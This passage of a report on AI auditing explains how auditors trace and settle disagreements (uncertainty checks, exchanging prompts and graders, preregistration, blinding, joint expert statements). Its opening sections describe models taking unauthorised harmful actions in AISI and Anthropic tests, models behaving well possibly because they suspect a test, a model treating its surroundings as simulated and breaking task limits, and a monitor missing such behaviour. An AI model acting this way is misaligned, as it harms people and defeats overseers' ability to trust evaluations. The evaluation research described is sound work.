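| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but if the stated reasons are accurate, an auditor might expect GPT-5.5 to act where the obstacles are smaller and Opus 5.5 not to.

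Anthropic also found an improvement in its replays, where newer models, including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, began the unauthorised action 0% to 13% of the time. The size of the improvement varies between tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports earlier Anthropic simulations in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

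According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better alignment training (training meant to make a model act as intended) may have contributed to the improvement in its newer models. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to training, because evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is being tested) increased at the same time. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. The newer Anthropic models raised it much more often, and may have behaved well because they suspected a test.

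These positions are closer than they sound. Anthropic says training may have helped, and AISI says its test can't show whether it did. AISI had faced the same problem in an earlier set of tests. Opus 4.7 never continued an act of sabotage in those tests, but AISI advised caution, partly because models were becoming more aware of being evaluated.

More tests of the same kind won't show which explanation is right. Suppose the clinic's auditor types every prompt neatly, while patients make spelling mistakes. A new version of the chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of the auditor's prompts, down from 6%. Either the chatbot has become safer in general, or it has only become more careful with neatly typed questions. Testing another 2,000 neat prompts would make the 1% figure more precise, but it wouldn't distinguish between these explanations. Testing 200 questions copied from real patients would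 be more useful, because they would include the spelling mistakes missing from the auditor's prompts.

Bayes' rule expresses the same point. If $T$ is the training explanation, $A$ is the awareness explanation and $D$ is the test result, then

$$\frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(A \mid D)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(A)} \times \frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid A)}.$$

When both explanations predict the result equally well, the last fraction is 1, so the test does not change the odds.

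Only one of AISI's 300 runs of Mythos 5.1 reached the last stage. At Mythos 5's rate, about 180 would have. If training had changed nothing, awareness of being tested must have stopped almost all of those 180 runs. This is possible, especially if a tempting chance to break the rules itself makes a model suspect a test. But awareness would have had to work so consistently that a combination of training and awareness seems more likely than awareness alone.

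### Evidence that could separate the explanations

A useful test changes something that should affect the behaviour under only one of the explanations. In 2025, Palisade Research and researchers at Google DeepMind disagreed about whether models were resisting shutdown or following ambiguous instructions. Clarifying the instructions tested this because it should stop the behaviour only if ambiguity had caused it.

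The same approach works for evaluation awareness. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task they could cheat on, with and without an opening line saying that the task measured agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. An auditor comparing the two models would therefore find an improvement of 23 percentage points without the line and 46 with it.

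Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards, so the small effect on Fable 5.1 is weak evidence that awareness doesn't fully explain Mythos 5.1's good results. It is weak because taking a shortcut is very different from harming a stranger, and the model may have suspected a test even without the line. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days, on one task, and calls the findings very tentative.

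Auditors can also try to build tests that models don't recognise. AISI has developed software that imitates the working environment of a coding agent inside an AI company, and models working in it mention much less often that they might be in a test. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic says that Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated is "not always verbalized".

Realistic tests can also put outsiders at risk. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI allowed internet access in July to give models the tools a real attacker would have. AISI has since committed to running such tests without internet access until it has stronger controls, according to Bot Mutiny. This will make the tests safer for outsiders, but models may recognise them as tests more easily.

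Records of ordinary use avoid the problem of artificial tests, but serious misbehaviour may be too rare to appear in a small sample. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a random sample of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of containing no examples. A larger sample requires automated monitoring, which can miss serious cases. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look justified. The developer also usually holds the records, so an independent auditor needs its cooperation.

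The third source of evidence is the model's internal activity, which may reveal awareness that the model doesn't put into words. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic measures this. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far the model treated the situation as a test in a way that affected a choice. The share of transcripts scoring 6 or more was 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

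These percentages come from Anthropic's own audits, so they don't show how often the models recognised AISI's scenarios. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic reports how common awareness is but says little about how much it changes behaviour or in which direction. A more direct experiment would be to suppress the internal signs of awareness and rerun the same scenarios. If the unauthorised actions returned, awareness had probably been preventing them. But suppressing those signs might also disrupt other parts of the model's reasoning, and the experiment requires access to the model's internals.

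### When a model thinks its surroundings are simulated

A model may also conclude that its surroundings are simulated without suspecting that its own conduct is being tested. This can make it look worse than it is, because it may do things in a simulation that it wouldn't do to real people. In 89% of its runs in AISI's second study, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% rate is hard to interpret. The researchers left the model out of the first study's main analysis for this reason.

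Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that when a model behaves badly while reasoning that its surroundings are simulated, evaluators still treat the behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure. Mythos 5 reasoned this way in July and was wrong. The researchers also cite an OpenAI report that a model showed this kind of awareness in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic, which was real work. GPT-6 Astra's actions broke the limits of its task whether or not its surroundings were real.

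A developer could object that this approach is one-sided, because auditors would count bad behaviour even if the model thought nobody could be hurt, but discount good behaviour if it suspected a test. Auditors treat the two differently because a model that acts badly whenever it believes its surroundings are simulated will harm people when that belief is wrong, while good behaviour in a recognised test reveals little about what the model does at other times. A model can still earn a favourable verdict by behaving well in tests it doesn't recognise, but auditors must first establish that it didn't recognise them.

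## Tracing a disagreement to its source

AISI and Anthropic could compare their explanations of the July incident because they started from the same records. Two auditors who worked separately may have only each other's reports. They can trace their disagreement to its source in five steps.

1. Confirm that both audits tested the same version of the system and asked the same question. If one auditor used ordinary patients' prompts and the other used hostile ones, they need to agree on a question before going further. The model's name isn't enough to establish the version. Even a model that anyone can download may run in several forms, with its internal numbers rounded more or less coarsely to save memory.
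2. Reproduce each result from its own data and code. Someone should also read the code, because running it again will repeat any mistake in it.
3. Check whether the gap between the results is larger than their stated uncertainties can explain.
4. Exchange one choice at a time. For example, rerun the first audit with the second auditor's prompts and leave everything else alone.
5. Name what remains. If the exchanges explain only 6 points of an 8-point gap, the auditors should report the other 2 points as unexplained.

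### Comparing the gap with the stated uncertainty

Measurement laboratories use a simple check for the third step. If two laboratories report $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the same object, and their stated 95% uncertainties are $U_1$ and $U_2$, then

$$E = \frac{|x_1 - x_2|}{\sqrt{U_1^2 + U_2^2}}.$$

The denominator is the 95% uncertainty of the difference, provided the two laboratories' errors are independent. If E is 1 or less, the stated uncertainties are large enough to explain the difference.

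Suppose one auditor reports 12 ± 3% harmful answers and another reports 20 ± 4%. Then $E = 8/\sqrt{9 + 16} = 1.6$, above the limit of 1. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide less than twice in a thousand times, so almost certainly either at least one auditor has understated the uncertainty or the two measured different things.

The clinic's original auditors found 3% and 6.5%, which gives an E of about 0.84. (E is the z ratio divided by 1.96, so this restates the earlier calculation.) The auditors should test more prompts before looking for a difference in method. But a low E doesn't prove that two methods agree, because large uncertainties can hide a real difference. If the auditors who reported 12% and 20% had each claimed an uncertainty of 10 points, E would be only 0.57.

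Auditors often understate uncertainty because they confuse repeatability with reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a measurement with the same method and equipment, and reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories measure the same thing. Suppose the first auditor runs the test three times and gets 11%, 12% and 13%, while the second gets 19%, 20% and 21%. Each auditor's results have good repeatability, but reproducibility is poor. An auditor who bases the stated uncertainty only on repeat runs, or only on the number of prompts, leaves out the variation that arises because another competent auditor would do some things differently.

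### Exchanging one choice at a time

Suppose audit A finds that 4% of a chatbot's answers are harmful and audit B finds 12%. The auditors have confirmed that they tested the same version, and the gap is too large for luck. They used different prompts and different graders, so they run the two missing combinations:

| | A's grader | B's grader |
|---|---|---|
| A's prompts | 4% | 5% |
| B's prompts | 9% | 12% |

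Replacing only audit A's prompts with B's raises the figure from 4% to 9%, and replacing only the grader raises it from 4% to 5%. Together, these increases account for 6 points of the 8-point gap between the audits. The other 2 points appear only when both the prompts and the grader change. This could happen if, for instance, B's prompts draw out more subtle harm and B's grader is better at spotting it.

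The size of each contribution therefore depends on the order of the exchange. If the prompts change first, they account for 5 points and the grader for 3. If the grader changes first, it accounts for 1 point and the prompts for 7. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\text{prompts: } \frac{5 + 7}{2} = 6 \qquad \text{grader: } \frac{3 + 1}{2} = 2$$

which add up to the full 8 points. Game theorists use the same rule, called the Shapley value, to divide a joint profit among partners.

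The table also shows that the choice of prompts reverses the verdict. At the clinic's 5% limit, the chatbot passes with A's prompts and fails with B's, whichever grader the auditors use. They should therefore argue about the prompts first, as the auditors of the hiring tool should argue about the cutoff.

Exchanging graders usually takes less work than exchanging prompts, because a new grader can mark answers that the first auditor saved, while new prompts mean running the chatbot again. The comparison is also less affected by chance, because both graders mark the same answers.

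The work grows quickly as the number of differences between audits increases. Six differences produce 64 combinations and 720 possible orders of exchange. Auditors can use fewer runs by starting from audit A and switching each choice on its own to audit B's version, then doing the reverse from audit B. This takes 12 extra runs. If a choice has about the same effect in both directions, that effect probably doesn't depend much on the other choices. If the effects differ widely, the auditors can use their remaining runs to test combinations that include that choice.

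### Scope, measurement and weighting in company ratings

Researchers have done this kind of accounting on a large scale for the environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings that investors use to choose among companies. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, compared with about 0.99 for credit ratings.

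Berg and his co-authors sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, then divided the disagreement among three sources:

- Scope: one agency covers something that the other leaves out, such as lobbying.
- Measurement: both agencies cover the same thing but measure it differently. One may judge labour practices by staff turnover, and another by the number of court cases.
- Weighting: the agencies give the same category different importance in the overall rating.

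They estimated each agency's weights by finding the combination of category scores that best matched its ratings. To isolate measurement, they gave both agencies the same weights for the categories they shared, so any remaining difference in that part had to come from the scores. Weighting was whatever the other two sources didn't explain. The table gives four of the 15 pairs and the average of all 15:

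| Pair of ratings | Scope | Measurement | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| KLD and MSCI | 81% | 17% | 3% |
| Moody's ESG and Refinitiv | 19% | 79% | 2% |
| Sustainalytics and Refinitiv | 12% | 66% | 22% |
| S&P Global and MSCI | 59% | 52% | −10% |
| Average of all pairs | 38% | 56% | 6% |

KLD and MSCI belonged to the same company and probably used similar data, so they differed mostly in scope. The negative figure for S&P Global and MSCI means their different weights partly offset their differences in scope.

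The agencies could most easily agree on weights, but on average this would remove little of the disagreement. Differences in measurement are harder to fix. The correlation between agencies was only 0.59 even on whether a company's chair and chief executive are separate people, which should be a plain fact.

Berg and colleagues also found that when an agency gave a company a good score in one category, it tended to give that company good scores in others. This "rater effect" explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. One possible reason is that analysts specialize in particular companies and form a general impression of each. An auditor who grades all of one AI system's answers could also form a general impression that influences each grade.

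The percentages depend on what counts as the same category. If the researchers had treated only identical indicators as shared, all the disagreement would have come from scope, because the agencies had no identical indicators. With a broader set of categories, the share for measurement rose to 60%. Under an alternative statistical method, scope mattered as much as measurement, though weighting still played a minor role. Auditors who divide up a disagreement this way should therefore agree on the categories first.

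### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have run joint tests partly to find out why their results differ. Their network, founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

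The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot in late 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All three put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked for step-by-step reasoning, but their scores still differed by more than 5 percentage points. They shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the text and how long an answer could be. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American score of 96.4%.

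The British score was 94.8%. The institutes gave uncertainties of ±0.6 for Britain and ±0.5 for the United States but didn't define them. E is about 2.0 if these are 95% uncertainties and just over 1 if they are standard errors. They are probably standard errors, because the usual GSM8K test has 1,319 problems, and a score of 94.8% on that many has a standard error of 0.6 points. But E assumes independent errors, and both institutes used the same problems, so it understates the disagreement. The remaining gap may therefore be real. One possible cause is the worked examples, which the American and Singaporean institutes shared. Britain could check by rerunning its test with their examples.

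On a reading test called SQuAD 2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. They scored the model with F1, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers:

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed and tuned for the test | 82.7 |

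The American and British scores are 9.4 points apart, and E is above 9 on any reading of the uncertainties. Nobody made a mistake, but the tests differed in both reasoning and instructions, so we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed to the gap. Finding out would take at least one more run, with step-by-step reasoning and basic instructions.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a second exercise, from early 2025, which tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on the same harmful requests translated into as many as ten languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and institutes with speakers of each language checked the grades. When a model's answers passed in one language and failed in another, annotators looked for the reason. In more than 80% of these cases, the answers themselves differed. In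 the rest, people had judged similar answers differently. For example, one model gave similar accounts in English and French of how someone might disable copyright protection, but only the French annotator thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

The Japanese institute's results come close to isolating the effect of changing the grader. An AI grader and human annotators marked the same 400 Japanese answers from each of two models. The AI grader marked 41 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the humans marked 81. For the second model, the counts were 11 and 30. The humans also rejected every answer that the AI grader rejected, so it missed harmful answers but raised no false alarms. If the limit were 5% unacceptable answers, the second model would pass with the AI grader (2.75%) and fail with the human annotators (7.5%).

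Correcting for the AI grader's mistakes is difficult here because the grader caught 51% of the unacceptable answers from one model and 37% from the other. An auditor who used the first rate to correct the second model's count would estimate 22 unacceptable answers instead of 30. With counts this small, the difference in catch rates could be luck. The annotators could also see the grader's verdicts and which model had written each answer, which may have made them agree with the grader more often.

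### The 2025 exercise on AI agents

The network's third exercise, which it called its largest so far, varied the test settings more systematically. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office tested two openly released models on hacking tasks. Their common baseline was a limit of 2.5 million tokens, ten attempts at each task, the same tools and the same temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is). Each institute then changed one setting and kept the others fixed.

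The choice of benchmark mattered most. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68% of the tasks in Intercode but 11% of those in Cybench, which uses professional-level problems. Two auditors who each reported a single score for "hacking ability", one from each benchmark, could easily reach opposite verdicts. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect overall.

As the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39%, while Model F's was much less affected. This may be because Model F ran with other settings that ruled out unlikely words, so the same temperature increase may have changed the two models' word choices by different amounts. The published summary of key findings swaps the two models and attributes the decline to Model F, an error readers can catch only by checking the detailed results.

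The exercise also showed why auditors need to test explanations that look obvious in the logs. Doubling Model E's token limit to 5 million on Cybench produced almost no additional successes, even though the model had hit the original limit in about 81% of its failed attempts, because it was using its tokens unproductively. AISI's later tests found that more capable models can make better use of a larger budget, so auditors would need to repeat the exchange for each model.

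An exchange can also change less than the testers intend. When testers removed the tool for running Python programs, the models often ran Python from the command line instead, so their scores fell only slightly but they used many more tokens.

Some faults would affect every institute's scores equally, so comparing the scores wouldn't reveal them, and someone has to read the transcripts. For example, the instructions for one task gave the name of a file to open as "encrypt.txt", but the actual file was "encrypt.py", and this directly caused four out of ten attempts to fail.

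The network has since published guidance. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria and graders when comparing models. It allows more variation in prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may prevent another from showing what it can do. If evaluators adjust a test as they go, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Another auditor could use that record to choose which exchanges to try first.

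Smaller joint tests continue. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes one run with South Korea to check whether agents can complete ordinary multi-step tasks without leaking sensitive data.

### Missing logs, retired models and interacting choices

Auditors can exchange graders only if they share the model answers they saved. If one auditor kept only the final scores, the other can't tell whether the model gave a harmful answer or the grading software misread a harmless one. The three institutes in the 2024 pilot could trace the gap between their results because they shared their code and output logs as well as their scores.

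Some auditors have good reasons not to share everything. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that network members agree evaluations should in principle be repeatable but haven't settled what evaluators should share. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a Canadian proposal for openness about methods, with exceptions for material such as questions about biological weapons or effective ways around a model's safeguards. Two auditors could still exchange such material privately if the developer's terms of access allow it.

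Disagreements about retired models are harder to trace because once a developer withdraws a version, auditors can regrade its saved answers but can't give it new prompts. In the example of audits A and B, the auditors had already tried both sets of prompts, so they could fill in the whole table as long as they had saved the answers. They could not try a third set, or find out whether a longer time limit would have changed the result. The joint exercises mostly avoided this problem by testing models that anyone can download and keep. An auditor of a commercial chatbot usually depends on the developer to keep the old version running.

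Even with complete records, dividing a gap among choices that interact can be somewhat arbitrary. Suppose A's figure stays at 4% with either B's prompts or B's grader alone, but rises to 12% with both. Averaging over the order in which the changes are made assigns 4 points to each, although neither has any effect alone. The auditors should then report the combination as the cause and publish all four results so that readers can see why.

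The remaining disagreement may also be about the standard itself. In the exercise on agents, annotators had to decide whether an agent acts safely if it sends a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing identifying details. People could read the same transcript and disagree, so better logs wouldn't settle the question, but the auditors could now ask the clinic directly.

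## Procedures for settling a disagreement between auditors

Once two auditors have traced their disagreement to a particular choice, they still have to decide which option to use. If they argue about it after seeing the results, each has a reason to favour the option that supports their own verdict. Scientists and courts have several procedures for this, and most of them make both sides commit to something before they know whom it will help.

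### Preregistration and registered reports

To preregister a study, analysts write down the target quantity, the analysis and the threshold before they collect any data, and deposit the plan somewhere that records the date. Readers can then compare the finished report with the plan. For a registered report, a journal also sends the plan to reviewers and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. The reviewers can correct a weak method while it is still easy to change.

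In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease from before and after 2000, when researchers began registering their main outcome in advance. They found that 17 of the 30 earlier trials showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Other factors may have contributed to both gaps. Better routine care may have made new benefits harder to find after 2000, and psychologists may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

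The evidence for preregistration without journal review is weaker. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) cites early evidence that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results. But when Olmo van den Akker and colleagues (2024) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that weren't preregistered, they found neither difference. Preregistration probably changes little when the plan is vague or nobody checks it.

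Auditors also need a way to report things they didn't plan to look for. Brundage and colleagues recommend preregistered protocols but want auditors to be free to widen their scope when a problem emerges. Vaccaro's template allows for both by having researchers label each analysis as confirmatory (a planned test) or exploratory. If the clinic's auditor notices the chatbot revealing another patient's details, the auditor should report it at once, because one case proves that it can happen. An unplanned finding that the chatbot gives worse answers to older patients needs a new test on fresh prompts. An auditor who makes 20 unplanned, independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ chance of at least one false alarm.

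Preregistration is easier to evade with language models, because an auditor can test the model privately and then register whichever plan worked. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of a test of whether irrelevant numbers sway a model's estimates. Depending on the version, the models showed a strong humanlike effect, no effect or the reverse. The preregistration template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models researchers tried before settling on the plan.

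Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose running the registered plan on the first suitable model released afterwards, since nobody can tune a plan to a model that doesn't exist yet. They tested this on two tasks known to have no effect to find. In one, models judged which of two daily food diaries was lower in calories, for 100 pairs. On both tasks, when a set-up produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model about 73% of the time.

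On the diary task, that figure is weak evidence about deliberate tuning. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model picked the second day in at least 53% of pairs. A coin tossed 100 times gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, so false effects due only to luck would fail to repeat about 69% of the time.

An auditor hired to examine a particular chatbot can't wait for the next model, but can commit to test cases that don't exist yet. For a hiring tool, these could be next month's applicants.

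There are now several proposals to preregister AI evaluations. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues describe a protocol in which evaluators register their plan and later justify any departures from it. They suggest that the protocol could serve as the requirements in an evaluation contract. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, calls for developers to state what results would have changed their conclusion and whether they registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party.

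Few evaluators preregister their plans yet. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected records for 635 benchmarks and found no links to preregistrations, though its system gathers most of its information automatically and may have missed some. One exception, *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change* (2026), froze its plan on 3 October 2026 with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any edit, and logged every later change. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI, also registered a plan and listed its deviations. It reports that the plan was registered before the paper was posted, but a plan has to predate the results to rule out selective reporting.

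### Adversarial collaboration

Two auditors can preregister different plans and end up where they started. In an adversarial collaboration, they have to agree on one plan.

In 2001, Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published the model for settling such disagreements through joint experiments. Kahneman had shown that people often judge a woman described as a former activist more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig argued that the error would disappear if researchers asked how many out of 100 such women fit each description, and worded the question less ambiguously. The two designed experiments together, with Mellers as arbiter. Asking for numbers was not enough to remove the error, but it disappeared when the experimenters also used Hertwig's wording and removed unrelated items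 from the list of descriptions. Hertwig and Kahneman still interpreted the results differently.

Their paper recommends a procedure for others. Both sides say in advance which results would change their minds, at least somewhat, and the arbiter records what they say. Both sides also accept that the first study will probably be inconclusive, so each may propose another after seeing the results. The arbiter controls the data and can publish with one side if the other withdraws.

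Kahneman later used the method to resolve a dispute over money and happiness. He and Angus Deaton had reported in 2010 that day-to-day happiness stopped rising above an income of about $75,000, while Matthew Killingsworth reported in 2021 that it kept rising. With Mellers again helping, Kahneman and Killingsworth reanalyzed Killingsworth's data and published a joint paper in 2023 in which both revised their conclusions. Happiness levelled off only among the unhappiest fifth or so of people. The 2010 questions were too crude to distinguish degrees of happiness among people who were already fairly happy, so they mostly detected changes in unhappiness.

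Concessions seem to be unusual. In 2025, a consortium published a test of two theories of consciousness, with 256 participants and predictions that the theories' supporters had approved in advance. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither camp gave up its theory. In a 2022 lecture, Kahneman said that people hardly ever change their minds about things that matter to them. No one has a good count of how often opponents concede, but a researcher choosing this method should expect a clearer disagreement more often than a concession.

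A study of AI risk published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024 had a similar result. It brought together 22 people, one group worried about AI and the other sceptical of the danger. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. After weeks of discussion, neither had moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the gap.

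Agreement may be the wrong measure of success. *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026), a template for disputes about theories, counts a project as successful if it produces a substantial new insight, such as a new objection or an improved version of the theory. An auditor's client needs more than an insight, but even if neither auditor concedes, the client gets a test that both accepted as fair, which is more useful than two tests that each side rejects.

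There seems to be no published case of two opposing AI auditors completing a full adversarial collaboration. AISI and Anthropic discussed their findings on the July incident but published separate analyses.

### Blind analysis

In a blind analysis, someone disguises the data or part of the calculation so that the analysts can't see how their choices push the result. The analysts settle the method, then remove the disguise and accept the answer. According to UBC's *Blind Analyses*, the physicist Dunnington did this in the early 1930s when measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. His formula included an angle in his apparatus, and he used a rough value for it until he had finished the analysis. He measured it properly only afterwards, so he couldn't steer towards the answer he expected.

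Physicists now use more elaborate ways to hide the answer from analysts. *The hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 at long distances* (2024) reports a calculation needed to predict the magnetism of a particle called the muon. One researcher gave two analysts five altered versions of a formula, and the analysts had to find one procedure that worked for all five. The team put the five results on the same scale and checked that they agreed, without yet knowing the true value. The analysts then applied the procedure unchanged to the real formula.

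*Sterile-neutrino search based on 259 days of KATRIN data* (2025) shows that errors can go undetected in a blinded analysis. Two teams analysed simulated data with different software, and moved on to the real data only after their results agreed. They then found an apparent signal of a new particle in one of the five measurement periods, at a confidence level of 99.98%. Because the other periods showed nothing similar, the physicists stopped to look for a fault. They found that they had wrongly combined data taken under different settings, and the corrected analysis found no new particle. The same error had affected another analysis of the data. The physicists looked for the error because the result surprised them, so they might have missed one that produced the result they expected.

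Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen (2025), in *Analysis Blinding as a Potential Means to Foster a Productive Collaboration*, describe a problem that auditors would recognise. They repeated three published psychology experiments as part of a larger project that asked the original researchers to approve each plan beforehand. Those researchers still raised concerns about data quality and coding after seeing the results. Some of the concerns were reasonable, but by then nobody could judge them impartially. Sarafoglou and Hoogeveen suggest giving the original researchers the new data with the outcomes shuffled among participants, so that these researchers can check for careless answers or faulty code and object before anyone knows whether the original finding has been replicated.

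A randomized comparison supports using blinding as well as preregistration. *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* compared 61 teams that preregistered their analysis with 59 that developed it on blinded data. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, probably because they had already seen the data's oddities when they planned their analyses. Blinding took about as much time as preregistration.

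The disguise has to hide the right thing. In the earlier hiring audit, leaving out incomplete applications raised the ratio of women's to men's selection rates from 0.72 to 0.77. The two ratios are related by

$$\text{ratio with incomplete applications counted} = \text{ratio without them} \times \frac{\text{women's completion rate}}{\text{men's completion rate}}$$

so the completion rates must have had a ratio of 0.72/0.77, or about 0.94. If a data manager shuffled only the tool's scores among the completed applications, the auditors would see a ratio of about 1 with the incomplete applications left out and 0.94 with them counted. They would know at once which option favoured the seller. Shuffling the applicants' recorded sex instead would hide this, but it would also hide the fact that women were giving up more often. The auditors should therefore decide how to treat incomplete applications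 before they see any data, and use blinding for problems they can't foresee.

AI analysts may need blinding too. A language model given the name of a hiring tool may draw on criticism of it from its training data. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) recommends hiding names from a model wherever one would hide them from a human analyst, but warns that other details can still reveal the identity. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026) describes agents that test their method on 10% of the data and complete a seven-point checklist, with a human review before they get access to the full result.

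### Several teams in parallel

A client could hire more auditors and combine their results instead of choosing between the original two. This is rare in AI evaluation. Reuel and colleagues found results from more than one party for only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs in their collection. Of the 181 sets of results that could be compared across organizations, 52% differed by more than the project's 5% threshold.

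Auditors should combine their measurements instead of voting on the verdict, because a vote discards information. Suppose five teams audit the hiring tool and get ratios of 0.74, 0.76, 0.77, 0.79 and 0.88. The median is 0.77, so the tool fails the 0.80 rule. The fifth team should be able to publish a dissent next to that result. If it got 0.88 because it left out applicants who already worked for the employer, readers can decide whether leaving them out was sensible.

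The benefit of adding teams is limited when they tend to make the same mistakes. If each team's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two teams have correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the average of $k$ teams is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}}.$$

If teams' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging the results of five teams reduces the error to 77% of one team's, and averaging 100 reduces it only to 71%. Adding a second auditor with different data or a different method can therefore reduce the error more than adding dozens with the same ones.

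This matters most for AI analysts, which are cheap but may share a language model. At the $1.68 per run that Miao and colleagues paid, 150 runs would cost about $250 and leave 100 usable analyses if a third failed screening, as in the study by Bertran and colleagues. Coordinating a hundred human teams would take months. But the AI analysts' instructions can shift their conclusions, so the two auditors should write the instructions together. People also have to check any choice that the AI analysts flag as decisive, since the experts who reviewed such flags for Liu and colleagues rejected most of them.

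AI analysts are probably most useful for finding gaps in a written plan. If 50 of them follow the same plan on the same data and report different ratios, some step in the plan is underspecified, and the auditors can fix that step before the real test.

### Joint expert statements

Courts often face experts who have reached opposite conclusions, and they can't wait for the field to settle the matter. In England and Wales, a civil court can order opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of the issues on which they agree and disagree, with a summary of their reasons. Their discussion normally stays out of the trial, so they can concede a point without having it quoted against them. The parties' lawyers are not allowed to tell the experts to avoid agreement.

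The experts may then give evidence together. Australian courts developed this practice, called concurrent evidence or, informally, "hot-tubbing". The judge takes the experts through the list of disputed issues one at a time, and each can answer and question the other directly. Under the usual procedure, the experts may testify days apart, and lawyers who know less about the subject question them.

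Many judges and lawyers like the procedure, but there is little evidence that it makes decisions more accurate, because courts seldom find out later which expert was right. It may also favor confident speakers over careful ones. The written statement has fewer drawbacks, and AI auditors could adopt it immediately. The clinic's auditors might agree on every answer the chatbot gave and disagree only on whether a dose above the label counts as harmful, and one page stating this would help the clinic more than two long reports.

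*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar procedure with AI models. In the usual debate format, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker model that acts as judge. In this study, the models instead listed their disagreements, examined the evidence together, and either agreed or identified the point that divided them. The judge chose the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a debate, but was still wrong in nearly two cases out of five.

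### Wrong methods and disputed values

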